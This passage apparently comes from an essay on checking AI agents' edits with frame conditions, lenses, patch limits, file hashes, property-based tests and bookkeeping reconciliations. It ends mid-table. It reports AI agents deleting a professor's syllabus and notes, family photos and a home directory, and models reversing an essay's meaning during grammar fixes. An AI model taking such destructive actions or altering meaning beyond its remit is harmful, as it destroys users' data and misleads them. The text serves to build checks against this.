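If the agent writes the lens, someone only has to check it once, and a program can then apply it to every month's ledger. But a useless lens can obey all the laws. For example, *get* could always show an empty page and *put* could always return the old ledger, as long as the empty page is the only permitted view. People therefore have to read what the agent wrote. If the laws hold, *put* is the better half to read because it determines *get*, while many different *put* functions can obey the laws with the same *get*. For any ledger *s*, *get*(*s*) must be the only view *v* for which *put*(*s*, *v*) = *s*.

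When the agent acts as *put*, a program can run *get* on the returned ledger and compare the result with the requested view. A match confirms that the train fare has moved and that no visible amount has changed. The check would also pass if the agent had erased every memo. A tester could look for side effects by giving the agent an unchanged view and checking whether the ledger comes back intact, but a model may behave differently when it has a real edit to make. Asking the agent to restore the old view would test Undoability, though this test has the same weaknesses as any other round trip.

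This last arrangement is still useful when no one can write an adequate *put*. Suppose the memo beside the train fare reads "charged to the travel budget". If the fare moves to Events, a program that copies the memo unchanged will leave it wrong. An agent acting as *put* could correct it, but the check can't distinguish that correction from damage, because *get* removes the memo before the comparison.

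## Checking that the rest of the document stayed the same

When the treasurer asks an agent to move the train fare from Travel to Events, everything else in the ledger should stay as it was, including any memos the agent can't see. Computer scientists call this requirement a frame condition. To state it exactly, we can divide the old document *s* into named parts and let *M* be the set of parts that the request allows to change. The new document *s*′ meets the frame condition if it has the same parts as *s* outside *M* and

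*s*′(*p*) = *s*(*p*) for every part *p* not in *M*

Each of the ledger's five entries has seven fields (a name, two accounts, two amounts, a receipt number and a memo), for a total of 35. The request allows only one field to change. A program can compare the other 34 with the old ledger and reject the file if any differ or if there is an extra entry.

This is often the most useful check for someone who won't reread the file. The treasurer remembers asking about the train fare and can look at that entry in a few seconds, but probably won't look at the receipt number for the server. The check also requires no knowledge of accounting.

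A frame condition also works for some edits that a round trip can't check. If the treasurer asks for a better introduction to the annual report, a program can still compare every later section with the original, character by character, since nothing there should differ. This catches a deleted comment that a parser would skip. An untouched file also passes this check.

### What the lens laws allow

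The two basic lens laws don't guarantee that hidden content survives an edit. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2020) show this in *Retentive Lenses* with a source that consists of a number and a piece of text, where the view is the number alone. They compare two versions of *put*. The first replaces the number and keeps the text. The second returns the old source if the number hasn't changed, and otherwise replaces the number and empties the text. With the train fare's amount and memo as the source, they give these results:

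| Old source | Saved view | First *put* | Second *put* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, "ask for the receipt" | 60 | 60, "ask for the receipt" | 60, "ask for the receipt" |
| 60, "ask for the receipt" | 65 | 65, "ask for the receipt" | 65, "" |

Both versions obey GetPut, because saving an unchanged 60 returns the old source. They also obey PutGet, because *get* returns 65 after someone saves 65. So a *put* for the full ledger could obey both laws and still erase every receipt number and memo as soon as the treasurer moved one train fare. Zhu and colleagues warn that programs for updating databases through views could lose important data this way.

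The optional PutPut law does rule out the second *put*. Changing the fare to 65 and back to 60 would leave the memo empty, whereas saving 60 directly would keep it. But even PutPut is weaker than a frame condition. Suppose *put* reversed the letters of the memo whenever the amount changed between even and odd. Changing 60 to 65 would garble the memo and changing it back would restore it, so all three laws would hold. The laws ensure that restoring the old amount also restores the memo, but the memo may be unreadable until then.

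### Linking the parts that should survive

Zhu and colleagues wanted a law that protects each part of the source as long as the matching part of the view survives, even if the rest of the view has changed. Their retentive lenses divide the source and the view into regions. Each region has a location and some content, which can include wildcards, written "_", that match anything.

1. *Get* returns the view and a set of links. Each link pairs a region of the source with a region of the view.
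2. Someone edits the view. The software keeps the links to view regions that still exist, updates their locations if they have moved, and removes the other links.
3. *Put* takes the old source, the edited view and the remaining links, and writes a new source.
4. When *get* runs on the new source, it must return the edited view and a set of links that includes all the remaining ones. Each linked source region must have the same content as before, though it may have moved.

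The last step contains the new law, Retentiveness. Let *L* be the set of links that *put* received and *L*′ the set that *get* returns afterwards. A link has the form ((*a*, *x*), (*b*, *y*)), where *a* and *x* are the content and location of the source region, and *b* and *y* are those of the view region. The law requires that

if ((*a*, *x*), (*b*, *y*)) is in *L*, then ((*a*, *x*′), (*b*, *y*)) is in *L*′ for some location *x*′

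In the ledger, one source region might be "Pizza, Cash 120, Events 120, 203, volunteers' evening", linked to the view region "Pizza, Cash 120, Events 120". The receipt number and memo belong to the source region, so *put* must preserve them as long as the pizza's row remains in the view, and moving the train fare can no longer erase them.

Whether *put* must keep the train fare's own memo, "ask for the receipt", depends on how the regions are defined. If a region covers the whole row, changing Travel to Events breaks the link, and *put* may erase the memo. If the region has a wildcard for the category, as in "Train fare, Cash 60, _ 60", the edited row still matches, so the link survives and *put* must keep the memo.

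The law protects nothing if a lens's *get* returns an empty set of links. Zhu and colleagues note that any such lens counts as retentive as long as it obeys the two older laws. They also designed a language for tree-shaped data, such as program code and XML files, and proved that every lens written in it is retentive. They provide editing operations that update the links as the view changes.

An AI agent that rewrites the whole view wouldn't use those operations, so a program would have to work out which parts of the original remained. It could match ledger entries by name, but matching the paragraphs of a rewritten report is harder. The agent could supply the links itself, but if it omitted one, a memo could lose its protection.

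### Restricting the agent to a patch

A more direct approach is to let the agent write only a small part of the file while a program copies the rest. Yang (2026), in *PatchWrite*, describes a system that does this for AI-drafted research papers in LaTeX. Other systems often regenerate a whole section to correct one citation, which gives the model a chance to alter every other sentence in the section. PatchWrite, published in August, works in five steps:

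1. The model sees the file with numbered lines and proposes a replacement for one range of at most 40 lines.
2. A program applies the replacement to a copy of the file.
3. The compile gate typesets the copy and searches the typesetter's log for fatal errors. Looking for a finished PDF isn't enough, because the typesetter often produces one despite an error.
4. The evidence gate checks citations and numbers. Each citation must already be in the bibliography, the project's citation records or the last accepted version, and each experimental number must appear in the log of the experiments.
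5. If the copy passes both gates, it becomes the new file. Otherwise the program discards it and keeps the last accepted version, which programmers call rolling back.

PatchWrite renumbers the lines after each accepted edit, which avoids the outdated line numbers that corrupted nearly every file in Althoubi's test.

Yang tested the method on 24 very short papers with eight kinds of planted fault, such as an invented citation or an unclosed formula. This gave 192 repair jobs. Each paper also stated that a model had 12 layers. That line survived in all 192 cases when a script repaired the fault with a patch, but in none when a script rewrote a whole block.

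Yang acknowledges that this contrast was built into the scripts. The rewriting script changed 12 layers to 16 every time, and the patching script always supplied the correct repair. The figures therefore don't measure how often a real model would damage the line. They do show that limiting what the script could write protected the line, and that the gates wouldn't have, because every rewritten paper compiled and passed the evidence check with the wrong number of layers.

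Yang then had two language models propose their own patches, with one attempt per job. Yang tested Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus twice, adding a sentence to the prompt the second time, and tested Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 only with the revised prompt.

| Result | Qwen, first prompt | Qwen, revised prompt | Kimi, revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches accepted | 75% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Accepted patches that fixed the fault | 93.75% | 84.9% | 91.1% |
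| Accepted patches that kept the "12 layers" line | 94.4% | 97.9% | 91.7% |
| Jobs that ended with the fault fixed by a patch | 70.3% | 84.9% | 79.7% |

Two kinds of fault caused all 48 of Qwen's rejected patches. The model tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which PatchWrite doesn't allow. After Yang told it to comment out the line instead, acceptance rose from 75% to 100%.

With the revised prompt, the number of papers fixed rose from 135 to 163, but the share of accepted patches that fixed the fault fell from 93.75% to 84.9%. The lower share makes the prompt look worse than it was. In 24 of the 29 remaining failures, the model had turned a faulty command into a harmless comment, but Yang's strict text search still found the command and counted the fault as unfixed.

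The revised prompt helped less with Kimi. Of Kimi's 24 rejected patches, 23 had a kind of fault that had never caused a Qwen patch to be rejected. Revising a prompt to prevent one model's usual faults may therefore do little for another model.

With the first prompt, eight of Qwen's accepted patches changed the "12 layers" line. Qwen also failed eight times to restore that line's exact wording after Yang had planted a formula error in it. Because the counts match, the changes were probably clumsy repairs rather than damage to an unrelated line.

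A more serious problem is that after a rejection, PatchWrite rewrites the whole section so that the job can finish, which removes the protection. Yang considers this the main risk in production. A treasurer would probably be better off with an unchanged file and an error message.

The gates also miss some errors. In one case, Qwen replaced an invented citation with a real one from the same paper that belonged to a different claim. The evidence gate accepted it because it checks only whether a citation is on record. The 40-line limit alone also wouldn't protect a short document like the treasurer's ledger, because all five entries would fit in one patch.

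Yang is the only author and is affiliated with Solus, the writing platform that uses PatchWrite. The test code is public, but the test papers were tiny and Yang wrote the faults by hand. An independent test on full-length papers would be much stronger evidence.

### Grammar corrections that change the meaning

Limiting edits to one part of the document doesn't help when someone asks for a grammar check of a whole essay, because any sentence could contain a mistake. The person wants the meaning to stay the same, and meaning is much harder for a program to compare than wording.

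Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, tested edits of this kind on 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Three small models, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, revised the essays under several instructions. The models still changed the meaning of essays when the instruction was to revise for grammar.

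In one example, a student had concluded that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America wasn't ready for them. Claude's grammar edit changed the reason to its opposite, that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which is an argument for the cars. The edit kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready but removed the "perhaps", and it added that the country should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently and enjoy their advantages.

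In the main experiment, however, models asked to correct grammar also received an expert's feedback on each essay, which could include advice on its claims and evidence. Abdulhai and colleagues repeated the test without this feedback and measured how far the essays' embeddings moved. For grammar edits, the shift was 0.012 for Gemini and 0.013 for GPT-5 Mini, compared with 0.033 and 0.042 with the feedback. So a plain request for grammar corrections seems to have changed the essays much less.

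This is only partly reassuring, because an embedding may barely change when an edit reverses a claim. To know how often this happened, people would need to read the essays and count the changed claims. Newer and larger models may also follow the instruction more closely.

A program could apply a frame condition to particular words, requiring every number, name, "not", "must" and "perhaps" to survive a grammar edit. This would catch the missing "perhaps" in the student's essay but not the reversed reason, since both versions contain "do not outweigh". Comparing the two texts would show that "perks" had become "drawbacks", but a person would have to notice that this change reversed the reason.

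The agent could instead return a list of corrections, each only a few words long, for the writer to accept or reject. A program would apply the accepted ones and copy the rest of the essay unchanged. The writer would still have to read the list, but it would usually be much shorter than the essay, and replacing "perks" with "drawbacks" would look odd in a list of grammar corrections.

### Correct edits with distant effects

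Some correct edits have to change text far from the passage the person mentioned. Suppose someone asks an agent to insert a new clause after clause 3 of a contract. The old clause 7 becomes clause 8, so a sentence on the last page that begins "Subject to clause 7" has to change too. A strict frame condition that allowed only the new clause would reject this edit, but would accept one that added the clause and left all the old numbers in place.

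To avoid this, whoever writes the check has to state what else should change. Let *e*(*p*) be the content that part *p* should have once the permitted effects have taken place. The condition becomes

*s*′(*p*) = *e*(*p*) for every part *p* not in *M*

For most parts, *e*(*p*) is simply the old content. For the others, a rule determines it.

| Request | What the agent may write | What must change elsewhere |
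|---|---|---|
| Move the train fare to Events | The fare's category | If the file stores category totals, Travel falls by 60 and Events rises by 60 |
| Insert a clause after clause 3 | The new clause | Old clause numbers from 4 upwards rise by one, in headings and in references to this contract |
| Rename the "Client" as the "Owner" | The defined term in its definition | Every other use of the defined term changes, and "a Client" becomes "an Owner" |

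This version requires the distant effects instead of only permitting them. The contract fails if the agent misses one reference to clause 7 or rewords the sentence around a reference.

The rules should not replace every "clause 7", because "Clause 7 of the 2019 lease" refers to another document and should keep its number. The word "client" may also appear in its ordinary sense. If the contract already calls someone else the "Owner", the renaming would give two parties the same name, and nobody could tell from the new text which one each sentence originally referred to. A program can guard against this by searching the old contract for the new term before allowing the edit.

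Some formats avoid distant effects by storing a fact only once. In LaTeX, an author can refer to a section by a label, and LaTeX fills in the number. Inserting a section then changes the numbers in the finished PDF, but no other line of the source file has to change, so a strict frame condition works again. The treasurer's ledger handles closing cash the same way.

The person delegating the work is unlikely to write these rules from scratch. An agent could propose them for approval before it starts editing, and software could then check its edits against the approved rules. If the agent wrote the rules afterwards, it could describe whatever it had done as permitted. A request such as "make the report more consistent" may have no precise rule, in which case a person has to read the changes.

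### From one file to a whole folder

Agents that can open and delete files can also cause damage outside the document they are working on. In November 2026, *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (Tom's Hardware) reported that Claude had deleted a year of constitutional law lecture notes and the current syllabus belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Baude later recovered the files through Dropbox.

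According to Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), Baude had asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old class notes and had then gone to lunch. Claude admitted the file deletion before Baude noticed it. In its message, quoted in PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły* (2026), Claude reported that it had found one wrong page citation but had not edited the notes, so it had also failed to do the task.

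A check on the old notes alone could not have revealed the missing syllabus. But the frame condition extends easily to a folder if we treat each file as part of a larger document. Before the agent starts, a program lists every file with its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. After the agent finishes, the program makes a second list and compares the two. For Baude's request, the rule would be that the page numbers in the old notes may change, every other file must keep the same hash, and no file may disappear. The missing notes and the missing syllabus would both violate this rule.

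Comparing hashes takes very little computation and works for any format, including files that no parser can read. It would reveal the loss even if the agent, unlike Claude in this case, didn't report its mistake.

The program also needs a copy of the folder so that it can restore deleted files. It would be safer to let the agent work on the copy and have the program transfer only the permitted changes to the real folder. This is PatchWrite's rollback on a larger scale, and the agent would never need permission to delete the originals.

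When a request involves moving files, the check should require every hash on the first list to appear somewhere on the second, because requiring every file to stay in its place would reject good work. Earlier in 2026, Futurism reported that the developer Nick Davidov had asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office tasks, to organise a desktop. Davidov said that the agent had deleted a folder of family photographs after mistaking it for an empty one. Under this rule, the agent could have renamed and moved the photographs, but losing any of them would have failed the check.

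The program also has to check more than the folder the agent is supposed to use. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it. A check limited to the backup folder would have missed the loss, and a list of hashes stored in the home directory would have been deleted too.

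## Property-based testing of the programs agents write

Comparing the old and new files shows whether an agent damaged one ledger. If the agent made the edit by writing a script, a tester can also run the script on hundreds of invented ledgers to see whether it damages any of them. Property-based testing automates this. A person states a rule the program should always obey, and a library generates inputs and looks for one that makes the program break it.

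Claessen and Hughes (2000), in *QuickCheck*, introduced a tool of this kind for the programming language Haskell. One of their first examples is a function that reverses a list. Reversing a list twice should restore it, so the programmer writes

*reverse*(*reverse*(*x*)) = *x*

and QuickCheck tries the rule on 100 random lists. It reports either that all 100 passed or which list failed. The programmer never has to work out what any particular list looks like in reverse. MacIver and Hatfield-Dodds's *Hypothesis* (2019) is a widely used library that does the same for Python.

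### A converter that loses a memo

Suppose the treasurer's accounting software reads CSV files, in which commas separate the fields on each line. The treasurer asks an agent for a converter with two functions. *Print* writes a ledger as CSV, and *parse* reads the CSV back. For every ledger *x*, a round trip should return the same ledger:

*parse*(*print*(*x*)) = *x*

To test this rule, the tester needs a generator, a small program that makes random valid ledgers. For each entry it picks a name, two accounts, a receipt number, a memo and a single amount, which it uses on both sides so that the entry balances. The library then runs the converter on each ledger and compares the result with the original.

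Suppose *print* simply joins an entry's seven fields with commas, while *parse* splits each line at the commas and keeps the first seven pieces. The test passes until the generator makes a ledger of, say, twelve entries in which one memo contains a comma. A person could spend a while working out which of the 84 fields caused the failure. The library therefore shrinks the ledger, trying smaller and simpler versions and keeping those that still fail. It might finish with a single entry:

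| Name | Out of | Into | Receipt | Memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cash 1 | Office 1 | | , |

*Print* turns this entry into `A,Cash,1,Office,1,,,`. *Parse* finds eight pieces, keeps seven and returns an entry with a blank memo. The example has little left in it except the comma, so the cause is easy to see. The agent can fix the fault by putting quotation marks around each memo, but the next run may well fail on a memo that contains a quotation mark.

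The first version of QuickCheck didn't shrink its counterexamples, meaning it didn't look for smaller inputs that also failed. An early user, Andy Gill, added the feature, but programmers had to supply a function that listed smaller versions of each value. In *Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation*, MacIver and Donaldson (2020) explain how Hypothesis avoids this work. A generator builds each input from a series of random choices. Hypothesis shortens or simplifies the series and runs the generator again on the result. In their example, a program crashes on unbalanced trees, and Hypothesis shrinks a failing tree built from 25 yes-or-no choices to one built from seven.

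This method also keeps the small examples valid. Hypothesis reruns the generator, which uses one amount for both sides of an entry, so every entry still balances. A tool that edited the ledger directly might reduce 60 to 1 on only one side of the train fare, and the converter would correctly reject the result.

### When there is a script to test

A property-based test checks a reusable program rather than a single edited document. A pass is evidence that the converter will handle next month's ledger. It doesn't show that the file the agent just returned is correct, because the agent may have run a working converter on last year's ledger, so the treasurer should still compare the files. A tester can also check the lens laws by generating random ledgers and edited views.

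The method helps most when the agent writes a script that makes the edit instead of retyping the file. If the script has a bug, the same input will usually trigger it again. An agent that could write a script may still retype the file, and then there is no program to test.

A tester could instead ask the agent to make the same kind of edit to 300 generated ledgers. Those 300 runs would give an estimate of how often the agent damages such ledgers, but the agent might still drop the pizza from the real one. For a direct edit, the treasurer needs to check the returned file itself, for example by balancing the entries and comparing them with the old version.

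Some scripts aren't worth testing this way either. If a script only replaces "Travel" with "Events" on line 3 of one file, the treasurer can learn more, and faster, by comparing the old and new versions of the file. If a script assigns expenses to categories by keyword, no general property can establish that the train fare belongs under Travel. The agent would do better to put the categories it chooses in a short table that the treasurer can read, and have a tested script apply the table to the ledger.

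### Comparing two runs of the same script

A script that adds up spending by category has no inverse, since many ledgers have the same totals. A tester also doesn't know the right totals for a random ledger without writing a second program to calculate them. A metamorphic relation avoids both problems, because the tester only has to compare the script's outputs for two related ledgers. For example, shuffling the entries must not change any category's total:

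*totals*(*shuffle*(*x*)) = *totals*(*x*)

This catches a script that skips the last entry, because shuffling usually puts a different entry last. It misses a script that counts every amount twice, because the wrong totals are the same in any order. To catch that error, the tester can use another relation, in which adding a Travel entry of 10 at the top of the ledger must raise the Travel total by 10 and leave the other totals unchanged.

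Even the shuffling rule can raise a false alarm. Many programs store decimal amounts as floating-point numbers and round slightly at each addition, so adding the same amounts in a different order can change the last digit. Claessen and Hughes note that in QuickCheck, addition is associative for whole numbers but not for floating-point numbers. The script should count in whole cents, or the test should ignore tiny differences.

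### What 300 passes show

Let *p* be the probability that the script fails on a ledger from the generator. If the ledgers are independent, the probability that *n* of them all pass is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* were 3/*n* or higher, this would be at most

(1 − 3/*n*)<sup>*n*</sup> < *e*<sup>−3</sup> ≈ 0.05

After *n* passes, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. That limit is 3% for the usual default of 100 tests and 1% for 300. A script that fails on 1% or more of the generated ledgers has less than a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests. The passes must all come after the last change to the script.

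This limit applies only to ledgers like the ones the generator makes. If the generator builds memos from letters and spaces, the converter that loses commas will pass three million tests. Allowing every character may not help much. Suppose a generator chooses among 100,000 characters with equal probability, and each ledger has 50 memo characters in total. About one ledger in 2,000 will contain a comma, so there is an 86% chance that none of 300 tests will include one. The failure rate for these ledgers is below 1%, as calculated. But if a tenth of the treasurer's memos contain commas, the converter will damage almost every 50-entry ledger.

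Claessen and Hughes note that when test data match real use, testers can draw statistical conclusions about failures in practice. They also describe relying on unrepresentative test data themselves. They tested a program that makes two formulas match by filling in their variables, and every property passed. Then they found that in over 95% of the relevant tests, one of the formulas was just a variable, which made the problem trivial. A custom generator reduced the trivial cases to between 20% and 25%. For the ledger, the generator could reuse names and memos from old ledgers, with extra punctuation. A formal proof would cover rare inputs too, but only for the behaviour that someone has specified.

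### Planting errors to test the tests

In mutation testing, testers plant known errors in a program and count how many the property tests detect. The table shows four faulty versions of the category-totals script, each run on random ledgers with at least one entry.

| Planted error | Shuffling the entries | Adding a Travel entry of 10 at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the last entry | Caught | Missed |
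| Counts every amount twice | Missed | Caught |
| Reports zero for every category | Missed | Caught |
| Counts anything named "Train fare" under Events | Missed | Missed |

Together, the two relations catch three of the four errors. They miss the last one because the generator almost never names an entry "Train fare". Adding that name to the generator's list would expose the error.

A more common measure is code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run. *Etna* (2026), which describes a platform for evaluating generators, uses planted errors instead because higher coverage doesn't always make tests better at finding bugs. For example, the shuffling test can run every line of the script that counts amounts twice and still pass.

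An arbitrary change to the code may not break the property a tester cares about. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023) therefore used a language model to write faulty versions of a function, each meant to violate a particular property. The share of these versions that a test catches measures how well it checks that property, but not how well it catches errors that nobody planted.

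Property-based tests may add little where programmers have already written good tests by hand. In *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), property tests of four software modules caught only three of 366 planted errors that the existing tests missed, though they caught 6 to 33 times as many errors per test. The paper also describes 13 property tests that caught 12 errors as first written and 21 after their expected results were anchored differently. Its subtitle refers to an expectation "that moves with the fault". This would happen if a test of the treasurer's script calculated the expected totals with the script's own rounding function. An error in that function would change the expected and actual totals equally, so the test would pass.

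### An agent that tests Python packages

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, had an agent do the whole job. The agent is a prompt for Claude Code with six steps:

1. Identify the target, such as a file or a function.
2. Read its code and documentation.
3. Propose properties that the code or documentation supports.
4. Write Hypothesis tests.
5. Run the tests and examine any failures. If a failure looks like a false alarm, revise the test.
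6. Report the bugs that seem genuine.

The researchers ran the agent with Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 Python packages. They chose 30 of the packages themselves and drew the other 70 at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. The agent wrote 984 bug reports at a total cost of $5,474, or $5.56 per report.

Two of the researchers reviewed 50 reports. They judged 56% to be valid bugs (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%) and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting, although their initial judgements often differed. When they used a stricter rubric to select the 21 most promising reports, 18 were valid.

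The paper estimates a cost of $9.93 per valid bug by applying the 56% to all 984 reports. This is probably a little low, because the sample excluded the fifth of the reports that a model ranked lowest. If none of those were valid, the cost would be about $12.40. Neither figure includes the time people spent reviewing reports.

One of the bugs closely resembles a failed split of the treasurer's ledger. A function called `slice_dictionary`, in a package for Amazon's cloud service, is meant to divide a collection of labelled values into chunks. The agent's test recombined the chunks and compared the result with the original. Hypothesis shrank the failure to a collection of two items and a chunk size of one, for which the function returned the first item twice and lost the second. The maintainers accepted a patch.

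The agent also found a function that gave every list the same hash. This is a loss of injectivity rather than a round-trip failure. A program that used these hashes to detect changes to lists would have missed every change.

The agent was less successful with a function that calculates the date of Easter. It tested whether Easter always falls on a Sunday and found years in which it apparently didn't. The maintainers replied that the behaviour was intended, because the function supports different calendar systems, though they agreed it was confusing. The property didn't match what the function was supposed to return, even though it sounds indisputable.

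### Properties that are wrong or too weak

Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, ran the same agent with the much newer Claude Opus 5 on ten programs, including databases and compilers. They examined 30 of its test failures and found that 9 were real faults. Of 30 failures from an earlier tool that doesn't run or revise its own tests, 4 were real. The samples are too small to show which tool is better, but most of the failures examined from both were false alarms.

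Review removed most of the false alarms. In a larger search for bugs, an AI agent filtered the failures, and then the researchers read and reproduced each candidate before reporting it. They reported 180 bugs. Maintainers confirmed 109, of which 65 were new, rejected 3, and had not yet answered on the rest. Of the 180, 156 were wrong results rather than crashes or similar failures, so a test could find them only by checking the output. Round trips were the main check in 3.5% of the agent's tests, compared with 21.3% for metamorphic relations.

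A property can also be true but too weak. Naziri and colleagues give the example of a sorting program tested only for whether its output is in order. A program that drops half the list can pass that test. The test should also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input, just as a test of the ledger split should require every entry to still be present afterward.

It is easier to get models to write properties that run than properties that catch errors. In *PROGRESS* (2026), 64 of 880 generated properties failed on the original program, before anyone had planted an error in it. The researchers discarded all 64 as false positives, which is reasonable for an experiment but could hide real bugs in the original. *Towards LLM-assisted High-Quality Property Generation for Solidity Smart Contracts* (2026) tested models on programs that run on a blockchain. Giving the models two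 examples produced more properties that ran, but they didn't catch more planted errors. For at least four programs, every combination of model and prompt produced properties that either wouldn't run or caught nothing.

Even with the right property, a model may write a generator whose inputs don't trigger the bug. For *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, choosing ones that ordinary random inputs would rarely trigger. They left out the core functions for encoding and decoding data because round-trip tests would catch bugs there too easily. Models told to write property-based tests from the documentation found 42.1% to 83.4% of the bugs.

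The researchers examined a sample of the misses. In 31%, the test had discarded the inputs that would have revealed the bug, and in another 31%, the generator's range of values didn't include them. A test of the treasurer's converter would have the first flaw if it skipped every ledger that the converter refused to read, because it could never show that the converter wrongly refuses memos with commas.

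Models also did better when asked to be thorough. Claude Opus 4.8 found 39.3% of the bugs when asked only to write a failing test, because it tended to stop after the first bug, and 81.2% when told to use Hypothesis and test the documented rules. Better tools may also help with the generators. *Ephyra* (November 2026) describes a testing framework in which models help write generators and shrinkers, subject to rules that define a valid input.

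### Who should write the property

If the agent that wrote the script also writes its tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both. Suppose the treasurer asks for total spending, and the agent counts the grant as spending in both the script and the test. The test will pass even though the total is wrong. *PROGRESS* reports an extreme case in which EvoSuite, an automatic test generator, caught none of 562 planted bugs because it derived its expected results from the faulty code.

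In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) tested whether a separate session of the same model would write better tests than the session that wrote the program. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services from written specifications, along with its own tests. A fresh session then wrote more tests, first from the specification alone and later with access to the program. Of 46 planted faults, the original session's tests caught 85.1% on average and the fresh session's caught 95.4%.

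All of the gain came from two of the three services. The original programs were correct, so a shared misunderstanding can't explain the difference. The first session had implemented some subtle behaviour correctly but hadn't tested it. If someone later changed the script and broke that behaviour, the old tests would still pass.

Using a different company's model to write the tests didn't help here. GPT-5.5's tests also caught 85.1% of the faults, but this was only one pair of models, so the result may reflect GPT-5.5's ability at this task rather than the value of a second provider.

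The fresh session's tests were not reliable enough to approve or reject programs automatically. Fewer than 1% were wrong, but a single wrong test is enough to block a correct program. Wrong tests blocked correct programs in 8 of 15 runs, even after the researchers corrected a fault in their test software. Most of the wrong tests required behaviour that the specification had left open. But working from the specification before seeing the code led the model to raise at least one question about unclear requirements in 91% of runs.

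The treasurer would do well to agree on the rules in plain words before the agent writes the script. Someone who can't program can easily review rules like "every entry goes into exactly one file" and "grants are not spending". A fresh session can then turn the rules into tests without seeing the script. If a test fails, the treasurer can look at the shrunken ledger and decide whether the script or the rule is wrong. Claessen and Hughes found that their own errors split about evenly between programs, specifications and generators. They considered specification errors worth finding too, because these reveal misunderstandings about what the program does. For example, a failing ledger with a single refund might show the treasurer that nobody has decided whether refunds reduce spending.

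## Financial records

A treasurer who delegates the ledger can check it with rules that bookkeepers worked out long ago to catch their own mistakes. The table lists four that a program can run, roughly in order of how much they catch. A subledger is a detailed list for one account, such as every unpaid invoice, and the general ledger is the main set of accounts.

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
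| Each cash entry matches one payment on the bank statement | Lost, invented and altered payments | Wrong categories, and entries that involve no cash |
| Opening balance plus movements equals the recorded closing balance | A lost or altered payment | Errors that cancel, and wrong categories |
| The subledger adds up to its account in the general ledger | An error in only one of the two | The same error in both |
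| Debits equal credits (the two sides of an entry) | An amount changed on one side | An error on both sides, or a whole missing entry |

Comparing individual payments lets the treasurer catch errors that comparing closing balances would miss. If an agent deletes the pizza entry and raises the paper entry to 160, the closing balances can still match, but the individual payments won't, because the bank shows payments of 40 and 120 and the ledger has one of 160.

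The second check is useless if a program calculates the closing balance from the same entries it is testing, so someone must have recorded the balance of 700 beforehand.

Even the weakest check, that an entry's debits equal its credits, is worth running because it can catch errors that a comparison with the bank statement misses. For example, an entry that takes 60 out of Cash and puts 600 into Travel doesn't balance, but it matches the bank statement, which shows only the Cash side.

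### Why no total reveals the misfiled fare

If the agent moves the train fare from Travel to Events, even though the journey had nothing to do with an event, all four checks still pass.

| Check | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bank payment for the fare | 60 | 60 |
| Opening cash plus movements | 0 + 1,000 − 300 = 700 | 0 + 1,000 − 300 = 700 |
| Category lists add up to total spending | 40 + 60 + 120 + 80 = 300 | 40 + 0 + 180 + 80 = 300 |
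| Two sides of the entry | 60 = 60 | 60 = 60 |

The move subtracts 60 from one category and adds 60 to another, so it cancels in any sum that includes both. Only the totals for Travel and Events change, and none of the four rules determines what those should be. If the person who organises the events kept a separate list of spending, it would show 120 where the ledger shows 180. Comparing the two would reveal the error because the agent hadn't edited the list.

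A misclassification can change a company's profit while the books still balance. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model, Muse Spark 1.1, reviewed the costs a law firm had paid on behalf of clients. The firm had recorded $23,500 of outside lawyers' fees as an ordinary expense when it should have recorded them as an asset. The model compared the detailed list of client costs with the matching general ledger account, and both showed zero because the fees were missing from both. Three other comparisons also passed, and the model reported that the general ledger needed no adjustment.

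The model had found the relevant bills but hadn't opened the document on how to treat them. It then took the zero balance as evidence that nothing was wrong. The firm's recorded profit and assets were both $23,500 too low before tax, so the balance sheet still balanced.

### Sums in company reports

Public companies in the United States have to file their accounts in XBRL, a format that gives each figure a machine-readable tag. The filing also states which figures must add up to which others. In an example from CompSci Resources' *A Calculated Risk*, a company has liabilities of 110, shareholders' equity of 120 and a combined total of 230. The file links the total to each of its two components and gives each link a weight of 1. In general, the rule is

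total = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*n*</sub>*x*<sub>*n*</sub>

where each *x* is a component and its weight *w* is 1 if the component is added and −1 if it is subtracted.

If the figures don't add up, the software flags an inconsistency, according to XBRL International, which maintains the format. The report remains valid, partly because rounding can make correct figures appear inconsistent. For example, two amounts of 1.4 million add up to 2.8 million, but in whole millions the report shows 1 + 1 = 3. A 2023 revision of the standard improved the treatment of rounded figures.

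According to XBRL US, a data-standards body, the sum check will fail if a company mistypes a number or leaves out the link to one of the components. The company supplies these links, so its own file determines part of what the software checks.

XBRL US therefore has a Data Quality Committee that writes further rules, which companies can't edit. The US regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), runs some of them on incoming filings and warns the company if its filing breaks one. XBRL US's *Data Quality Committee Joint Meeting with SEC Staff* (2024) gives error counts for the five rules with the most errors in the first half of 2024.

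| Rule | Errors |
|---|---|
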